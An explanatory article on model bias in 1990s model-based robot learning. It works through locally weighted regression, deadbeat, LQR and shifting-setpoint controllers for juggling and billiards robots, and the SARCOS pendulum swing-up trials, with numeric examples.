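# Model bias in 1990s model-based robot learning

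## How did robots learn from models in the 1990s?

Model-based robot learning is a family of methods in which a robot learns a mathematical model of a task from its own experience and uses it to compute its movements. The model is a function that predicts the next state from the current state and a chosen action. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, a small group of researchers used such models to make robots juggle, play billiards and balance poles after very little practice. The models were never exactly right, and a robot can fail if it plans as though an inaccurate model were correct. Researchers later named this problem model bias, though the main papers of the time use the term "modeling error".

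Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1990s. By 1997 both were affiliated with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta and with ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, Japan. Andrew Moore and his co-author Jeff Schneider worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. ATR housed the SARCOS Dextrous Arm, a roughly human-shaped hydraulic robot arm with seven degrees of freedom (independent joint movements). Two cameras tracked the task 60 times a second. Schaal (1997) reported in *Learning From Demonstration* that the arm carried out its acceleration commands only approximately, because of unidentified nonlinearities. Such errors are a good reason to learn a model from data rather than derive one from the machine's drawings.

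### The loop

A state is a list of numbers that describes the situation, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and an action is a command to the motors. The robot acts and records the state, the action and the next state. It fits a model to these records, uses the model to plan its next actions, tries them and adds the results to the data, then repeats the process. Aboaf, Drucker and Atkeson (1989) used an early version of this loop in *Task-level robot learning*. Their robot batted a ball upwards with a large paddle, fitted a polynomial surface to the errors in the ball's path and used that surface to refine its commands.

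In *Locally Weighted Learning for Control*, Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997) divided robot learning into modeling, exploration and policy design. Modeling is curve fitting, exploration determines where the training data come from, and policy design determines how the robot uses the model to choose actions. They complained that people often equate learning with curve fitting and don't address the other two parts. The parts are hard to separate in a robot because the actions it chooses with its current model determine the data it learns from next.

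A billiards robot shows the learning loop in its simplest form, because each shot ends before the next begins. The table measured 1.5 by 0.75 metres, and a computer chose a random position for the object ball in the half opposite the cue. The state was the object ball's position, which an overhead camera measured. The action was the view that a second camera, looking along the cue, should have just before the shot. The outcome was the point where the ball first struck a cushion. After every shot, good or bad, the robot added the record to its database and used the enlarged model to aim the next one. It began with no calibration of the table, the cue or the cameras.

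To sink a ball, the robot had to choose its action with better than 1% accuracy, and it reached a 75% success rate in under 100 shots. Atkeson and colleagues thought this was about as good as the set-up allowed, on the admittedly anecdotal evidence that the students who built the robot, one of them an MIT billiards champion, could do no better. Almost all the data came from shots that went in or nearly did, so the robot had learned very little about bad shots, but it did not need to know more about them to play billiards.

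### Forward models, inverse models and planners

A forward model takes a state and an action and predicts the outcome. When the outcome is the next state, the model is x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state and u is the action. An inverse model takes a state and a desired outcome and gives the action expected to produce that outcome.

An inverse model is the more convenient of the two because a single lookup yields an action. It can fail when different actions have the same outcome. For example, if the outcome is the square of the action, both −2 and 2 produce 4, but a model that averages them outputs 0, which produces 0. The failed attempt gives the robot data about the outcome 0 and none about the outcome 4, so it can repeat the mistake forever.

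With a forward model, the robot has to search for an action by trying candidates on the model until one has a predicted outcome close to the target. The advantage is that a failure corrects the model at exactly the state and action where the prediction was wrong. The billiards robot used both kinds of model, taking a first guess from the inverse model and improving it by searching with the forward model. However, failures only correct errors that make the predicted outcome look better than it is. Atkeson and colleagues noted that if a serious error makes a region of states look worse than it is, the robot never goes there, so the error stays.

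While a billiards shot needs one good action, balancing a pole needs a sequence of them, since each action changes the state from which the next one starts. The designer therefore writes a cost function for the computation to minimize. A common choice penalizes the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the action, summed over all time steps. A planner searches for the actions with the lowest total cost according to a model. It may return a single planned movement or a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state.

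Atkeson and colleagues showed that looking ahead can matter by simulating a puck on a hill with a thruster too weak to push it straight up. A puck that always thrusts towards the goal gets stuck on the slope. The best policy first drives the puck away from the goal and then thrusts hard towards it, so that the puck reaches the steep part with enough speed to climb it. The whole trip takes 23 time steps.

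Once the robot has a forward model, it can do all of this searching without moving. Schaal called such computed practice "mental simulations" and identified the principle behind it as certainty equivalence, which treats the model as a substitute for the real world. Under this principle, the robot takes the actions that would be best if the learned model were exactly right. The assumption is easy to overlook because it is built into standard formulas. For example, the usual method for designing a balancing controller computes the best policy for a given linear model and includes no term for the chance that the model is wrong.

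### Models with and without a fixed equation

A parametric model fixes the equation in advance and leaves a few constants for the data to settle. For a pendulum with a motor at its hinge, Schaal used

m l² θ̈ = −μ θ̇ + m g l sin θ + τ

where θ is the angle from upright, each dot marks a rate of change, g is gravity and τ is the motor's torque. Only the mass m, the length l and the friction constant μ remain to be found. Every observation bears on the same three numbers, so a short record goes a long way. But if the friction in the real hinge is not proportional to speed, no values of the constants will make the equation right. That is structural modeling error, and more data does not remove it.

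A nonparametric model has no fixed overall equation, and its shape comes from the stored data. These groups favoured locally weighted regression, which statisticians had developed for smoothing data. Atkeson and Schaal (1995) traced its origins in machine learning to the early 1960s, when Steinbuch and Taylor designed networks that stored their training data and looked up the nearest stored case. *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997), the companion to the survey on control, set out the procedure, which for one input and one output runs as follows.

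1. Store every observed pair (x, y). This is all the training there is.
2. When a query q arrives, compute the distance from q to each stored x.
3. Turn each distance into a weight, for example w = exp(−distance²/K). The constant K sets how quickly the influence of a data point fades with distance.
4. Find the line a + bx that minimises the sum of w(y − a − bx)² over the stored points.
5. Read off the prediction a + bq, then throw the line away. The next query gets a new one.

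Atkeson and colleagues described the fourth step with a physical analogy, in which a vertical spring connects each data point to a rigid rod. If all the springs are equally strong, the rod settles at the ordinary regression line. If the springs near the query are strengthened and the distant ones weakened, the rod tilts to follow the nearby points. With several inputs, a plane replaces the rod, and the arithmetic stays the same.

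### A worked example

Suppose there are three observations of the function y = x², at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and the aim is to estimate y at x = 1.5 with K = 1. The distances from 1.5 are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the weights are 0.105, 0.779 and 0.779. The weighted averages of x and y are 1.405 and 2.341. The slope is the weighted sum of the products of the x and y deviations from these averages, divided by the weighted sum of the squared x deviations. This is 1.539/0.612, or 2.52. The fitted line is y = −1.19 + 2.52x, which gives 2.58 at x = 1.5, compared with the true value of 2.25.

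Now ask for the value at 4, well outside the data.

| Query | Weight of (0, 0) | Weight of (1, 1) | Weight of (2, 4) | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.105 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 2.58 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.018 | 9.99 | 16 |

All three weights are tiny, but only their proportions affect the line, so the computation still works. The point at 0 has almost no effect, so the line passes almost exactly through the other two points and continues up to 9.99. The error here is 6, compared with 0.33 at 1.5, but nothing in the prediction itself indicates that it is worse.

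The data in this example contain no noise, so the whole error is what statisticians call bias, which is a narrower idea than model bias. A straight line cannot follow a curve exactly, and the error grows with the curvature and with the distance of the data from the query. A quadratic local model would fit this function exactly, but not a cubic. Atkeson and colleagues admitted that they had found no principled way to decide when to stop raising the order of the local model.

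### Why these groups chose it

Learning speed was the first priority because robot movements take time and wear out the machine. Atkeson and colleagues were frustrated with robots that kept repeating the same error and improved only slightly each time. The neural networks of the day adjusted their constants in small steps and had to be trained on each data point many times. In locally weighted regression, a new point has its full effect at the next query, and linear algebra gives the best-fitting line directly, so the fit cannot get stuck at a poor solution. *Memory-based robot learning* (Schaal and Atkeson, 1994) describes a robot that learned a difficult form of juggling within 40 to 100 trials, starting with no experience.

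The puck simulation gives a cleaner comparison. One version of the learner recorded transitions between the cells of a 60-by-60 grid, and the other used locally weighted regression to fill in transitions that the puck had never made. Over 150 trials, the grid learner used 26,297 more steps than the best policy would have needed, while the regression learner used 260 more. The regression learner did well because it relied on predictions about places it had not visited. Atkeson and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of sensor or actuator noise made the problem unrealistically easy for both learners, but they expected the advantage to carry over to noisy tasks.

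Another attraction of locally weighted models was that new data did not interfere with old. Atkeson and colleagues trained a neural network and a locally weighted model on 1,000 random samples of a simulated two-joint arm's dynamics, and both predicted the joint torques well at 1,000 other random points. They then trained each on ten attempts at one particular movement. Both learned the movement, but the network lost most of what it had learned about the rest of the arm's range, and enlarging it from 10 hidden units to 100 did not help. The locally weighted model kept its accuracy. The network never saw the old samples during the second round, which is an obvious objection to the comparison, but Atkeson and colleagues replied that anyone who keeps all the old data to prevent forgetting has already adopted a memory-based method and might as well weight the data locally.

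Storing all the data moves the work from training to lookup, so each query takes more computation. A 33 MHz processor took about 15 milliseconds to answer a query with ten inputs and five outputs from a database of 1,000 points, which was fast enough for a robot of the period.

The method also provided local estimates of its own reliability, which are the part most relevant to the trouble with planning. In *Assessing the Quality of Learned Local Models*, Schaal and Atkeson used only the data near the query to compute a prediction interval, a range around each prediction that widens where data are thin. One simple ingredient is the sum of the weights, which serves as a count of the data points that really contribute. In the worked example, the sum is 1.66 at the query 1.5 and 0.018 at the query 4, so a robot that checked it could have detected that almost no data supported the prediction at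 4. The intervals measure the effect of noise and sparse data, but they can be trusted only if the prediction is unbiased, which Schaal and Atkeson said is usually hard to determine.

### Planning on thin data

These robots could not collect data across their whole input space. Atkeson and colleagues noted that a robot with more than about eight degrees of freedom will not enter every significantly different configuration even once in its lifetime. This did not worry them much, because most useful tasks, such as billiards, require accuracy in only a small part of the space. Atkeson was more concerned in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A full model of how the SARCOS arm's hand responds to commands would have 21 inputs even if one ignored the actuators, and the few trials available would not provide enough data to make the model accurate, even near a successful movement.

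A planner makes the shortage worse because its search can go outside the slice. Suppose that y in the worked example is a cost and x an action, and that a planner searches between −2 and 2 for the action with the lowest cost. The best action is 0, which has a cost of 0 and is already in the data. For a query at −2, though, nearly all the weight falls on (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the line through those points predicts a cost of about −2. The planner therefore picks −2, where the real cost is 4. One trial would correct the prediction there, but the movement would fail, and the next search might find another gap.

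A robot can also learn without a model, from real trials alone. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) still described the same choice two decades later, and warned that learning without a model can be exceedingly slow. Robots in the 1990s could run few trials, so their designers mostly kept the model and had a planner treat it as accurate, even when it was fitted to only a handful of trials.

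## What did the juggling robots reveal about acting on a learned model?

Unlike a billiards robot, which can start again from a fresh table after a miss, a juggling robot has to make each hit from wherever the last one sent the ball. A small modeling error in one hit therefore makes the next hit harder. Atkeson's group at MIT worked on two such tasks, bouncing a ball on a paddle and the more difficult task of devil sticking. In both, the robots did poorly when they simply acted on their models, and the researchers had to change how the robots used those models.

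### Correcting the aim instead of the model

The paddle work grew out of a ball-throwing task from 1988. Aboaf and colleagues had the last link of a robot arm swing through a half circle and throw a rubber ball at a target 5.75 metres away. They had written the robot's models by hand. A ballistic model gave the release speed for a chosen landing point, and models of the arm's geometry, path and dynamics turned that speed into motor torques. The first throw overshot by 28 cm. Air resistance, the release angle, the torques or the measurement of the target could have caused the error, and finding out which would have taken many trial movements.

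They left the models alone and had the robot change its aim, as a person would:

new aim = old aim − (landing point − target)

The robot first aimed at its 5.75 m target, but the ball landed at 6.03 m, so it next aimed at 5.47 m and the ball landed at 5.97 m. It hit the target on the eighth attempt by aiming at 4.78 m, almost a metre short. Aboaf and colleagues presented this "task-level learning" as a way to compensate for structural modeling errors in the robot's lower-level systems.

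The method can work with a fairly bad model, but not an arbitrarily bad one, because the model turns each new aim into torques. With a perfect model, moving the aim by 1 cm would move the landing point by 1 cm. On this robot it moved the landing point by about 0.31 cm, so each throw removed roughly 31% of the error. If the landing point had moved by more than 2 cm for each 1 cm change in aim, or in the wrong direction, each correction would have made the next miss larger. *Model-Based Robot Learning* (Atkeson, Aboaf and colleagues, 1988) described models in this role as learning operators, which convert an error in performance into a corrected command.

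A faster version dropped the hand-written models after two throws and fitted a straight line to the results. Swings of 138 and 143 milliseconds had missed by 28 and 22 cm, and the line through those points reaches zero error at a swing of about 160 milliseconds. This version needed only five attempts. The method works only if the early throws land near the target, and Aboaf and colleagues suggested limiting how far the robot could extrapolate from them.

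To bounce a ball on a paddle, the robot needed eight component models, including one for the cameras and one for the impact. The paddle was 46 cm wide, and a timing error of 5 milliseconds could shift the landing point by 15 cm. The robot learned one corrected aim for the first hit and another for the second. When it used the second correction for all later hits, it averaged eight hits before losing the ball, and its runs ranged from 3 to 23 hits.

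The models were wrong by different amounts at different places on the paddle, so no single correction worked everywhere. Aboaf and colleagues took the 160 hits from these runs and fitted a flat surface to the front-to-back error as a function of where the ball had landed. This correction raised the average to ten hits. They then fitted another flat surface to the remaining errors and added it to the first, and the average fell to six. The errors followed a curve, and together the two flat surfaces shifted the aim by about 11 cm at the centre of the paddle, where the robot had already learned the right aim. A quadratic surface raised the average to 25 hits.

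Each average comes from only 10 to 20 runs, so the differences between six, eight and ten hits could be noise. The rise to 25 is much less likely to be noise, since the worst of those ten runs lasted 12 hits. Three of the runs reached 44 hits, where the software stopped the robot. The introduction to the same work reports more than 70 hits in a row, presumably from a later run without that limit.

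### The devil-sticking robot

In devil sticking, a juggler bats a centre stick back and forth between two hand sticks. *Robot juggling* (Schaal and Atkeson, 1994) used it as a case study of robot learning on a challenging dynamic task. The robot held its hand sticks on springs and dampers, which absorbed the impact, so the centre stick did not bounce and the robot had to throw it each time. A boom measured the centre stick's position and confined it to the surface of a sphere, which for small movements was close to juggling in a flat plane.

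Each hand had its own model. The state was the predicted position of the centre stick when it met the hand stick, described by five numbers, and five more described the throw. A forward model therefore had ten inputs and five outputs, compared with three inputs and one output for billiards. Every catch and throw added one record to the data. The stick was in the air for about 0.4 seconds, long enough for the robot to consult its model several times as its estimate of the stick's path improved.

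### Removing the whole error in one hit

The first controller used an inverse model. Before each hit, the robot looked up the throw that should take the centre stick from its current state to the desired one. Engineers call this deadbeat control because it tries to remove all the error in one step.

With the locally weighted model, the real robot achieved runs of up to 100 hits, but only after a lot of preparation. The experimenters found a workable throw by hand, varied each of its parameters systematically and fitted a single linear model to the results. A controller based on that linear model then generated about 100 hits of training data for the locally weighted model. Atkeson and colleagues reported that the robot could not learn from a small amount of initial data. They also found that the inverse model tended to get stuck performing poorly and repeat the same mistakes.

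The earlier example of squaring shows why the robot does not learn from the failure. Suppose y = u², and the robot wants y = 1 after trying u = −1 and u = 1. The inverse model averages these to u = 0, so the robot tries that, gets y = 0, and stores the action under the outcome 0, one unit away from the query at 1. The next lookup returns u = 0 again. If it counts only close neighbours, the new record has almost no influence, and if it also counts distant records, the best-fitting line through all three is u = 0 everywhere.

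A forward model stores the same failure under the action u = 0. If each record has the weight exp(−distance²), the attempt lowers the predicted outcome of u = 0 from 1 to 0.42, so a search for an action that gives y = 1 will no longer choose u = 0. In *Fast, Robust Adaptive Control by Learning only Forward Models*, Moore (1991) argued that a robot that occasionally gets stuck while learning will always be undesirable, whereas increasingly powerful computers could handle the extra calculation.

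Atkeson and colleagues next tried the two kinds of model together. The inverse model proposed a throw and the forward model predicted its result. If the prediction missed the desired state, the slopes of the local linear model gave a correction to the throw:

(slope of the outcome with respect to the throw) × (correction) = predicted outcome − desired outcome

The program subtracted the correction from the throw. It could repeat this calculation until the throw was too far from the stored data for the forward model to be accurate, which it could check crudely by measuring the distance to the nearest record.

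This combination failed in simulation without enough initial data around the setpoint, the state the controller tries to maintain from one hit to the next. Atkeson and colleagues blamed the size of the commands and the shortage of data.

The commands were large because the controller still tried to remove all the error at once. A big deviation, or just a bad measurement, required a big correction, which sometimes exceeded the robot's limits on movement and force. Big throws were also less accurate and tended to send the centre stick off in a random direction. The robot learned nothing from these hits.

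Data were scarce because ten inputs create a large space to cover. Halving the range of every input leaves a region with only 1/1,024 of the original volume. A thousand hits spread evenly over the full space would put about one hit in that region, far too few to fit a local model with ten slopes for each output.

Sparse data and large corrections make each other worse. Where the robot has little data, its model is inaccurate and its throws miss by more. Larger misses require larger corrections, which take the robot further from the throws it has already tried. A forward model can learn from a failed attempt, but the attempt has to produce an outcome that is informative about the task.

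### Spreading the correction over several hits

The second controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), removed the error gradually. It minimizes the sum of squared errors and squared actions, so it takes a large action only if that reduces future error enough to offset the penalty on the action's size. Locally weighted regression provided the linear model for this calculation.

A system with one state and one action shows how the calculation works. Let the linear model be x′ = 2x + u, where x is the error now and x′ the error one step later, and let each step cost x² + u². Without any action the error doubles at every step. Suppose the lowest possible total cost from x is px², for some number p. The best action then minimizes

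x² + u² + p(2x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −[2p/(1 + p)]x. Substituting this action into the cost gives p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p), so p = 4.236 and u = −1.618x. Under the linear model, each step leaves 38% of the error, while deadbeat control would use u = −2x and leave none.

On the robot, this approach "permitted successful devil sticking", though Atkeson and colleagues did not report how many hits it achieved. They set the balance between error and effort once and did not adjust it during learning. They still had to generate the training data manually and find a throw that would send the stick to the other hand. Many such throws existed, but nobody knew in advance which values of the five action variables would produce one.

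LQR also assumes that the linear model stays correct however far the state is from the setpoint. Atkeson and colleagues illustrated the danger with a system that has one extra term:

x′ = 2x + u + x²u

Near x = 0 the extra term almost vanishes, so the local linear model is still x′ = 2x + u and the gain is still 1.618. Substituting u = −1.618x into the true equation gives x′ = 0.382x − 1.618x³. The error grows when 1.618x² − 0.382 exceeds 1, which happens when x is above about 0.92. Atkeson and colleagues printed the limit as 0.95, but a few steps of the calculation starting from 0.95 show that the error already grows there.

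| Starting error | Linear prediction after one step | True error after one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.19 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.002 |
| 0.90 | 0.34 | −0.84 | 0.63 | −0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | −1.02 | 1.35 | −3.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.38 | −1.24 | 2.58 | −26.9 |

At x = 1, the action has twice the effect that the linear model predicts. The controller applies −1.618 and overshoots, although an action of −1 would have reduced the error to zero. On the next step the error is larger, the model is less accurate, and the controller overshoots by more. A better balance between error and effort would not fix this, because the controller's equation is wrong for large x. When Atkeson and colleagues applied dynamic programming to the full nonlinear model, the resulting actions agreed with those of LQR for small x but not for large x.

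Deadbeat control does even worse here. With u = −2x, the true equation becomes x′ = −2x³, and the error grows once x exceeds 0.71. The penalty on effort therefore gives LQR a wider safe region, even though the LQR calculation ignores modeling error. This fits the remark by Atkeson and colleagues that LQR is usefully more robust than deadbeat control when the linear models are imprecise. The example is only a calculation, and they did not report that the juggling robot failed in this way.

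### Moving the setpoint only where the model is reliable

The third controller kept LQR but also took over the job of collecting data. Schaal and Atkeson called it the shifting setpoint algorithm. On a short time scale, it holds the system near a setpoint, so that data accumulate there. On a longer one, it moves the setpoint towards the goal, but only while the model's predictions remain reliable. For devil sticking, Atkeson and colleagues described four steps:

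1. The robot repeats its poor initial throws, with small random changes, until it has a cloud of data for each hand. At this stage it manages two or three hits per trial at most.
2. For each hand, it predicts the result of every throw in the cloud from the surrounding data. The throw with the narrowest confidence interval becomes the setpoint, and an LQR controller keeps the hand near it until the local model passes a statistical test.
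3. It shifts the setpoints gradually towards the goal until confidence in the predictions falls below a threshold.
4. It collects more data there and shifts again, repeating the process until it reaches the goal.

The robot therefore starts with the throw whose result it can predict best, even if it is a bad throw for juggling. In Schaal and Atkeson's description, the program then moves this setpoint by calculating how far the predicted result is from the goal and using the slopes of the local model to find a change in the action that would remove a chosen fraction of that error. It checks the prediction interval at the new point before moving further. The goal was a place where the other hand had enough data to control the stick, so each hand had to learn to throw it there.

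Schaal and Atkeson first tried the method on a simulated car that had to cross a hilly landscape 10 metres long at a constant speed. After learning, the model predicted the car's next position to within 2 to 4 cm. They extended the landscape to as many as five dimensions, and the errors stayed about the same. This is a good result for a model with 15 inputs, but they tested it only from starting points inside the narrow band of data the car had collected.

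In a noisy simulation of devil sticking, the setpoints of the two hands came close enough together after about 40 trials on average. By then the simulated robot had stored about 400 hits, and afterwards it rarely dropped the stick. Schaal and Atkeson reported that the real robot, which had stronger nonlinearities and unknown sources of noise, needed 40 to 100 trials. Its performance jumped suddenly, so Atkeson and colleagues showed three separate learning runs instead of an average, which would have falsely suggested gradual improvement.

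The best run in the early account was 1,200 consecutive hits. By 1997 the record was more than 2,000, about 15 minutes of continuous juggling. Schaal and Atkeson compared this with people, who usually need about a week of practice at an hour a day to juggle decently. The experimenters helped the robot by choosing the state and action variables and supplying the initial throws, but it no longer needed the hundred prepared hits or a working throw found by hand.

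The best run went from 100 hits to more than 2,000, but the last controller differed from the first in both how it chose its actions and how it collected its data, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. In the LQR stage, gentler control was enough for successful juggling when people supplied the data. With the shifting setpoint algorithm, the robot could collect suitable data itself. Running that algorithm with deadbeat control would have helped to separate the two effects, but Atkeson and colleagues did not do this.

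The algorithm used the prediction intervals to decide where the robot should practise. Once it had chosen a setpoint, the LQR calculation still treated the local model as exact, so the robot relied on certainty equivalence, but only in a region where it had plenty of data. (Jeff Schneider later built the uncertainty into the choice of actions.) Schaal and Atkeson acknowledged that their learned controllers were only local and could not cope with larger perturbations. If something knocked the stick far enough off course, the robot lacked the data and the controller it needed to recover.

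### Errors that trials correct and errors they miss

The billiards robot did not need to move gradually towards a goal in this way. It reached its 75% success rate within 100 shots by aiming wherever its model predicted success. When no shot looked likely to succeed, as often happened early on, it considered the uncertainty of its predictions when choosing where to aim. Even a miss gave it usable data, whereas a bad throw in devil sticking could end the trial without producing any.

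Billiards is therefore the best case for learning from failure, because one failed shot tends to correct an optimistic error in the forward model. Atkeson and colleagues valued this because the robot explored without human guidance. In 1997, Atkeson argued that planners take advantage of modeling error. His argument concerns errors of this kind, which are a bigger problem when each failure is a whole movement.

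Pessimistic errors are different. Suppose a robot can choose among three actions, always takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, and corrects its prediction only for the action it tries.

| Action | Predicted cost at the start | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 1 |

The robot tries A, measures a penalty of 5 and corrects its prediction. It then tries B, which has a penalty of 3 as predicted, and keeps choosing B. C would have a penalty of only 1, but the robot never tries it because its model predicts 6. The error does not show up in the robot's records, since every new prediction for B is accurate. More practice will not help unless something makes the robot try C.

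A robot that avoids an action because its model overestimates the cost may still correct the error if the model generalizes, because data from one action also affect the predictions for similar ones. Trying action B could lower the predicted cost of action C, but it could also raise it. Atkeson and colleagues raised this problem when discussing the puck simulation, but they did not report a case on a real robot. Such a case would be hard to notice, because someone would have to make the robot try the action it avoids to discover the error.

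One remedy is to make unknown states look attractive, so that the robot tries them and corrects its estimates. The grid version of the puck learner did this by assigning a future cost of zero to every state it had not visited. But a robot that follows this rule has to visit many useless states to rule them out, and the grid version was by far the slower of the two. Atkeson and colleagues recommended exploring only where confidence in the model is low, since the point of a model that generalizes is to avoid having to try every action.

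The shifting setpoint algorithm explores more narrowly. It collects data along the edge of the region already explored, in the direction of the goal, and stops when it reaches the goal. Atkeson and colleagues noted that it could in principle get stuck, although this had not yet happened in practice. Even when it succeeds, it may miss steadier ways to juggle that lie outside the narrow band of data it collected, because it does not search for them.

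## Why did the first planned pendulum swing-ups fall short?

A juggling robot can often correct a bad hit on the stick with its next hit, but a robot swinging a pendulum upright has to get one continuous movement right. If it supplies too little energy, the pendulum falls back. In *Learning tasks from a single demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had the SARCOS arm attempt this task using a simple pendulum equation whose two constants it had to learn. The first two plans based on the fitted equation fell short. The robot succeeded only after Atkeson and Schaal replaced one fitted constant with a value that matched its data less well.

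### The task and the demonstration

The robot's hand held the axis of the pendulum, which initially hung straight down. Because the pendulum turned freely, the hand could not twist it upright and had to move the hinge from side to side until the pendulum swung to the top, where a separately learned controller balanced it. Atkeson described the task as a more complex version of balancing a broom. He chose it because people need practice to learn it and because success is easy to judge, since the pendulum either stays up or falls.

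The robot watched a person swing the pendulum up once with a horizontal hand movement. Its two cameras recorded the hand and the pendulum, and later recorded the robot's own attempts in the same way. The person's movement lasted about two seconds, or 120 frames at 60 frames a second.

The vision system had a delay of 0.12 seconds, or about seven frames. A pendulum turning at 4 radians per second moves about 27 degrees in that time. The robot therefore had little chance of correcting a fast swing from what it saw, so the planned movement had to be nearly right before it began.

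### Why copying the hand failed

In the first trial, the robot moved its hand along the path the person's hand had taken. The pendulum rose less than half the height it needed, then swung back and forth about the hanging position. Because a pendulum's potential energy is proportional to the height it gains, this one had received less than half the necessary energy.

The robot used no learned model and no planner in this trial, so model bias cannot have caused its failure. Atkeson attributed the failure to differences between the human's and the robot's task dynamics. The same hand path can have a different effect if, for example, the hinge has more friction or the grip is less stiff.

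The arm may also have contributed to the shortfall. A pendulum responds to the acceleration of its hinge, and a robot can follow a path closely while getting the accelerations badly wrong. If the human path included a back-and-forth movement of 1 cm to either side, three times a second, and the arm smoothed it away, the position would never be wrong by more than 1 cm, but the missing acceleration would reach 3.6 m/s², more than a third of the acceleration due to gravity. Schaal had already found that this arm carried out acceleration commands only approximately.

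*Robot learning from demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997), a second account of the work, lists five lessons from the swing-up experiments. The first is that simply mimicking the demonstrated motion is not adequate. The robot needed to find its own hand movement to produce the same effect on the pendulum.

### A cost function built from the demonstration

Atkeson and Schaal still used the demonstration, but as a target for the planner. The cost function penalized any departure from it. Atkeson wrote the cost of each frame as

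C = (θ − θᵈ)² + (θ̇ − θ̇ᵈ)² + (x − xᵈ)² + (ẋ − ẋᵈ)² + ẍ²

where θ is the pendulum's angle from upright, x is the position of the hand, and the dots mark rates of change. The letter d marks the values from the demonstration at the same moment. The action is the hand's acceleration, ẍ, and the last term charges for it. The planner minimizes the sum of these costs over the whole movement.

The formula has no explicit term for balancing or the upright position. In the human demonstration, the pendulum finished upright, so a plan that follows the demonstration closely also finishes there. Atkeson and Schaal described this as learning the criterion from the demonstration, but they fixed the form of the cost in advance and took only the values to match from the demonstration.

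This cost function lets the planner move the hand quite differently from the person if the model predicts a better pendulum movement as a result. With distances in metres and angles in radians, a hand 10 cm out of place adds 0.01 to the cost of a frame, while a pendulum half a radian (29 degrees) out of place adds 0.25.

Acceleration is penalized heavily by comparison, since 5 m/s² adds 25 to the cost of a frame. This strongly favors plans that use as little acceleration as possible, which tend to have little energy to spare if the model is wrong.

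### The pendulum equation

The model predicted the pendulum's turning speed one frame ahead. With suitable choices of direction for θ and x, the equation is

θ̇(next) = (1 − a) θ̇ + b (sin θ + ẍ cos θ / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The constant a represents drag, as the fraction of its turning speed that the pendulum loses in each frame. The constant b represents gravity divided by the pendulum's length, multiplied by the duration of a frame. These were the only two numbers the robot had to learn.

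The sine term is the turning effect of gravity, which is zero when the pendulum hangs straight down or stands upright. The cosine term is the turning effect of the hand. It is strongest at those two positions and zero when the pendulum is horizontal, because there the hand pushes or pulls along the pendulum's length and cannot turn it. The robot therefore has to accelerate its hand at the right moments, and its plan will mistime these accelerations if the model gets the timing of the swing wrong.

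The ideal value of b was 0.47, which corresponds to a pendulum about 35 cm long. But when Atkeson and Schaal fitted the equation to large data sets, they obtained 0.56, which corresponds to a length of only 29 cm. A hanging pendulum takes about 1.18 seconds to complete a small swing if b is 0.47, and 1.08 seconds if b is 0.56. After two seconds, the two predictions are about a sixth of a swing apart.

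If the equation had the right form and the data were representative, more data should have brought the estimate closer to the true value. Instead, the estimate settled 19% above the ideal value. This suggests a structural modeling error, in which the fitted constant compensates for something the equation leaves out. However, an error in the ideal value, such as one caused by measuring the wrong length, could produce the same gap.

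The equation assumes that friction is proportional to speed, that the hinge moves only horizontally, and that the hand's acceleration is known exactly. It has no term for dry friction in the hinge, for a hand that tilts or rises slightly, or for an arm that accelerates less than planned. A model of the arm's response would have needed the 21 inputs that Atkeson considered too many for the few trials available.

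### The five trials

The equation let the robot plan a full swing-up after a single trial. During the failed imitation, the pendulum had moved only in the lower half of the circle, but the sine and cosine terms apply at every angle, so two constants fitted to those low swings were enough to predict a full swing-up.

| Trial | How the hand movement was chosen | Drag constant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
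| 1 | Copy of the human hand path | None | Less than halfway up |
| 2 | Plan from the fitted model | 0.0073 | Closer, but short of upright |
| 3 | Plan from the refitted model | 0.010 | Closer than the copy, but still short |
| 4 | Plan with a higher drag constant | 0.015 | Overshot at 4 radians per second |
| 5 | Plan with an intermediate drag constant | 0.0125 | Success |

The planner produced these plans easily. Atkeson reported that both planning methods he tried worked well with learned parametric models. Trials 2 and 3 failed on the real robot, where the planned hand movement did not affect the pendulum as the model predicted.

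The fitted drag rose from 0.0073 to 0.010 when data from a faster swing were added to data from an attempt that had not got halfway up. This may be because the real friction grows more steeply than speed, as air resistance does, so that a fit to slow swings underestimates the losses in a fast one. The estimate would then still have been too low after the first three attempts, which all fell short and were slower than the movement the robot needed. Two fitted values are too few to establish this, and noise in the camera data could also explain the change.

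After the third trial, refitting the model changed little. The model fit the data about as well as its equation allowed, but the plan computed from it did not get the pendulum up. Atkeson and Schaal then stopped using the fitted drag constant and chose a value based on the result of the last attempt. With a value of 0.015, the pendulum overshot. They then tried 0.0125, halfway between that and the value that had fallen short, and the pendulum reached the top slowly enough for the robot to balance it.

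This was quick by the standards of the time and compares well with the ball-throwing robot's eight attempts. But there was only one sequence of trials, with one attempt at each setting, so we can't tell how often a plan with a drag constant of 0.0125 would have succeeded, or whether one with 0.010 sometimes would have.

### Tuning the drag for the result

The higher drag constant worked because it increased the predicted energy losses, so the planner had to drive the pendulum harder to reach the same target, whether or not the losses were real. According to the equation, if nothing else acts on the pendulum, it loses 45% of its turning speed in a second with a drag constant of 0.010 and 53% with a constant of 0.0125.

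A simple case gives an idea of how much harder. Suppose that the hand stays still while the pendulum coasts from the bottom to the top, and that b is 0.47. Without drag, the pendulum would have to pass the bottom at about 10.6 radians per second. With drag, it needs roughly this much extra energy:

- 17% for a drag constant of 0.0073
- 24% for 0.010
- 31% for 0.0125
- 38% for 0.015

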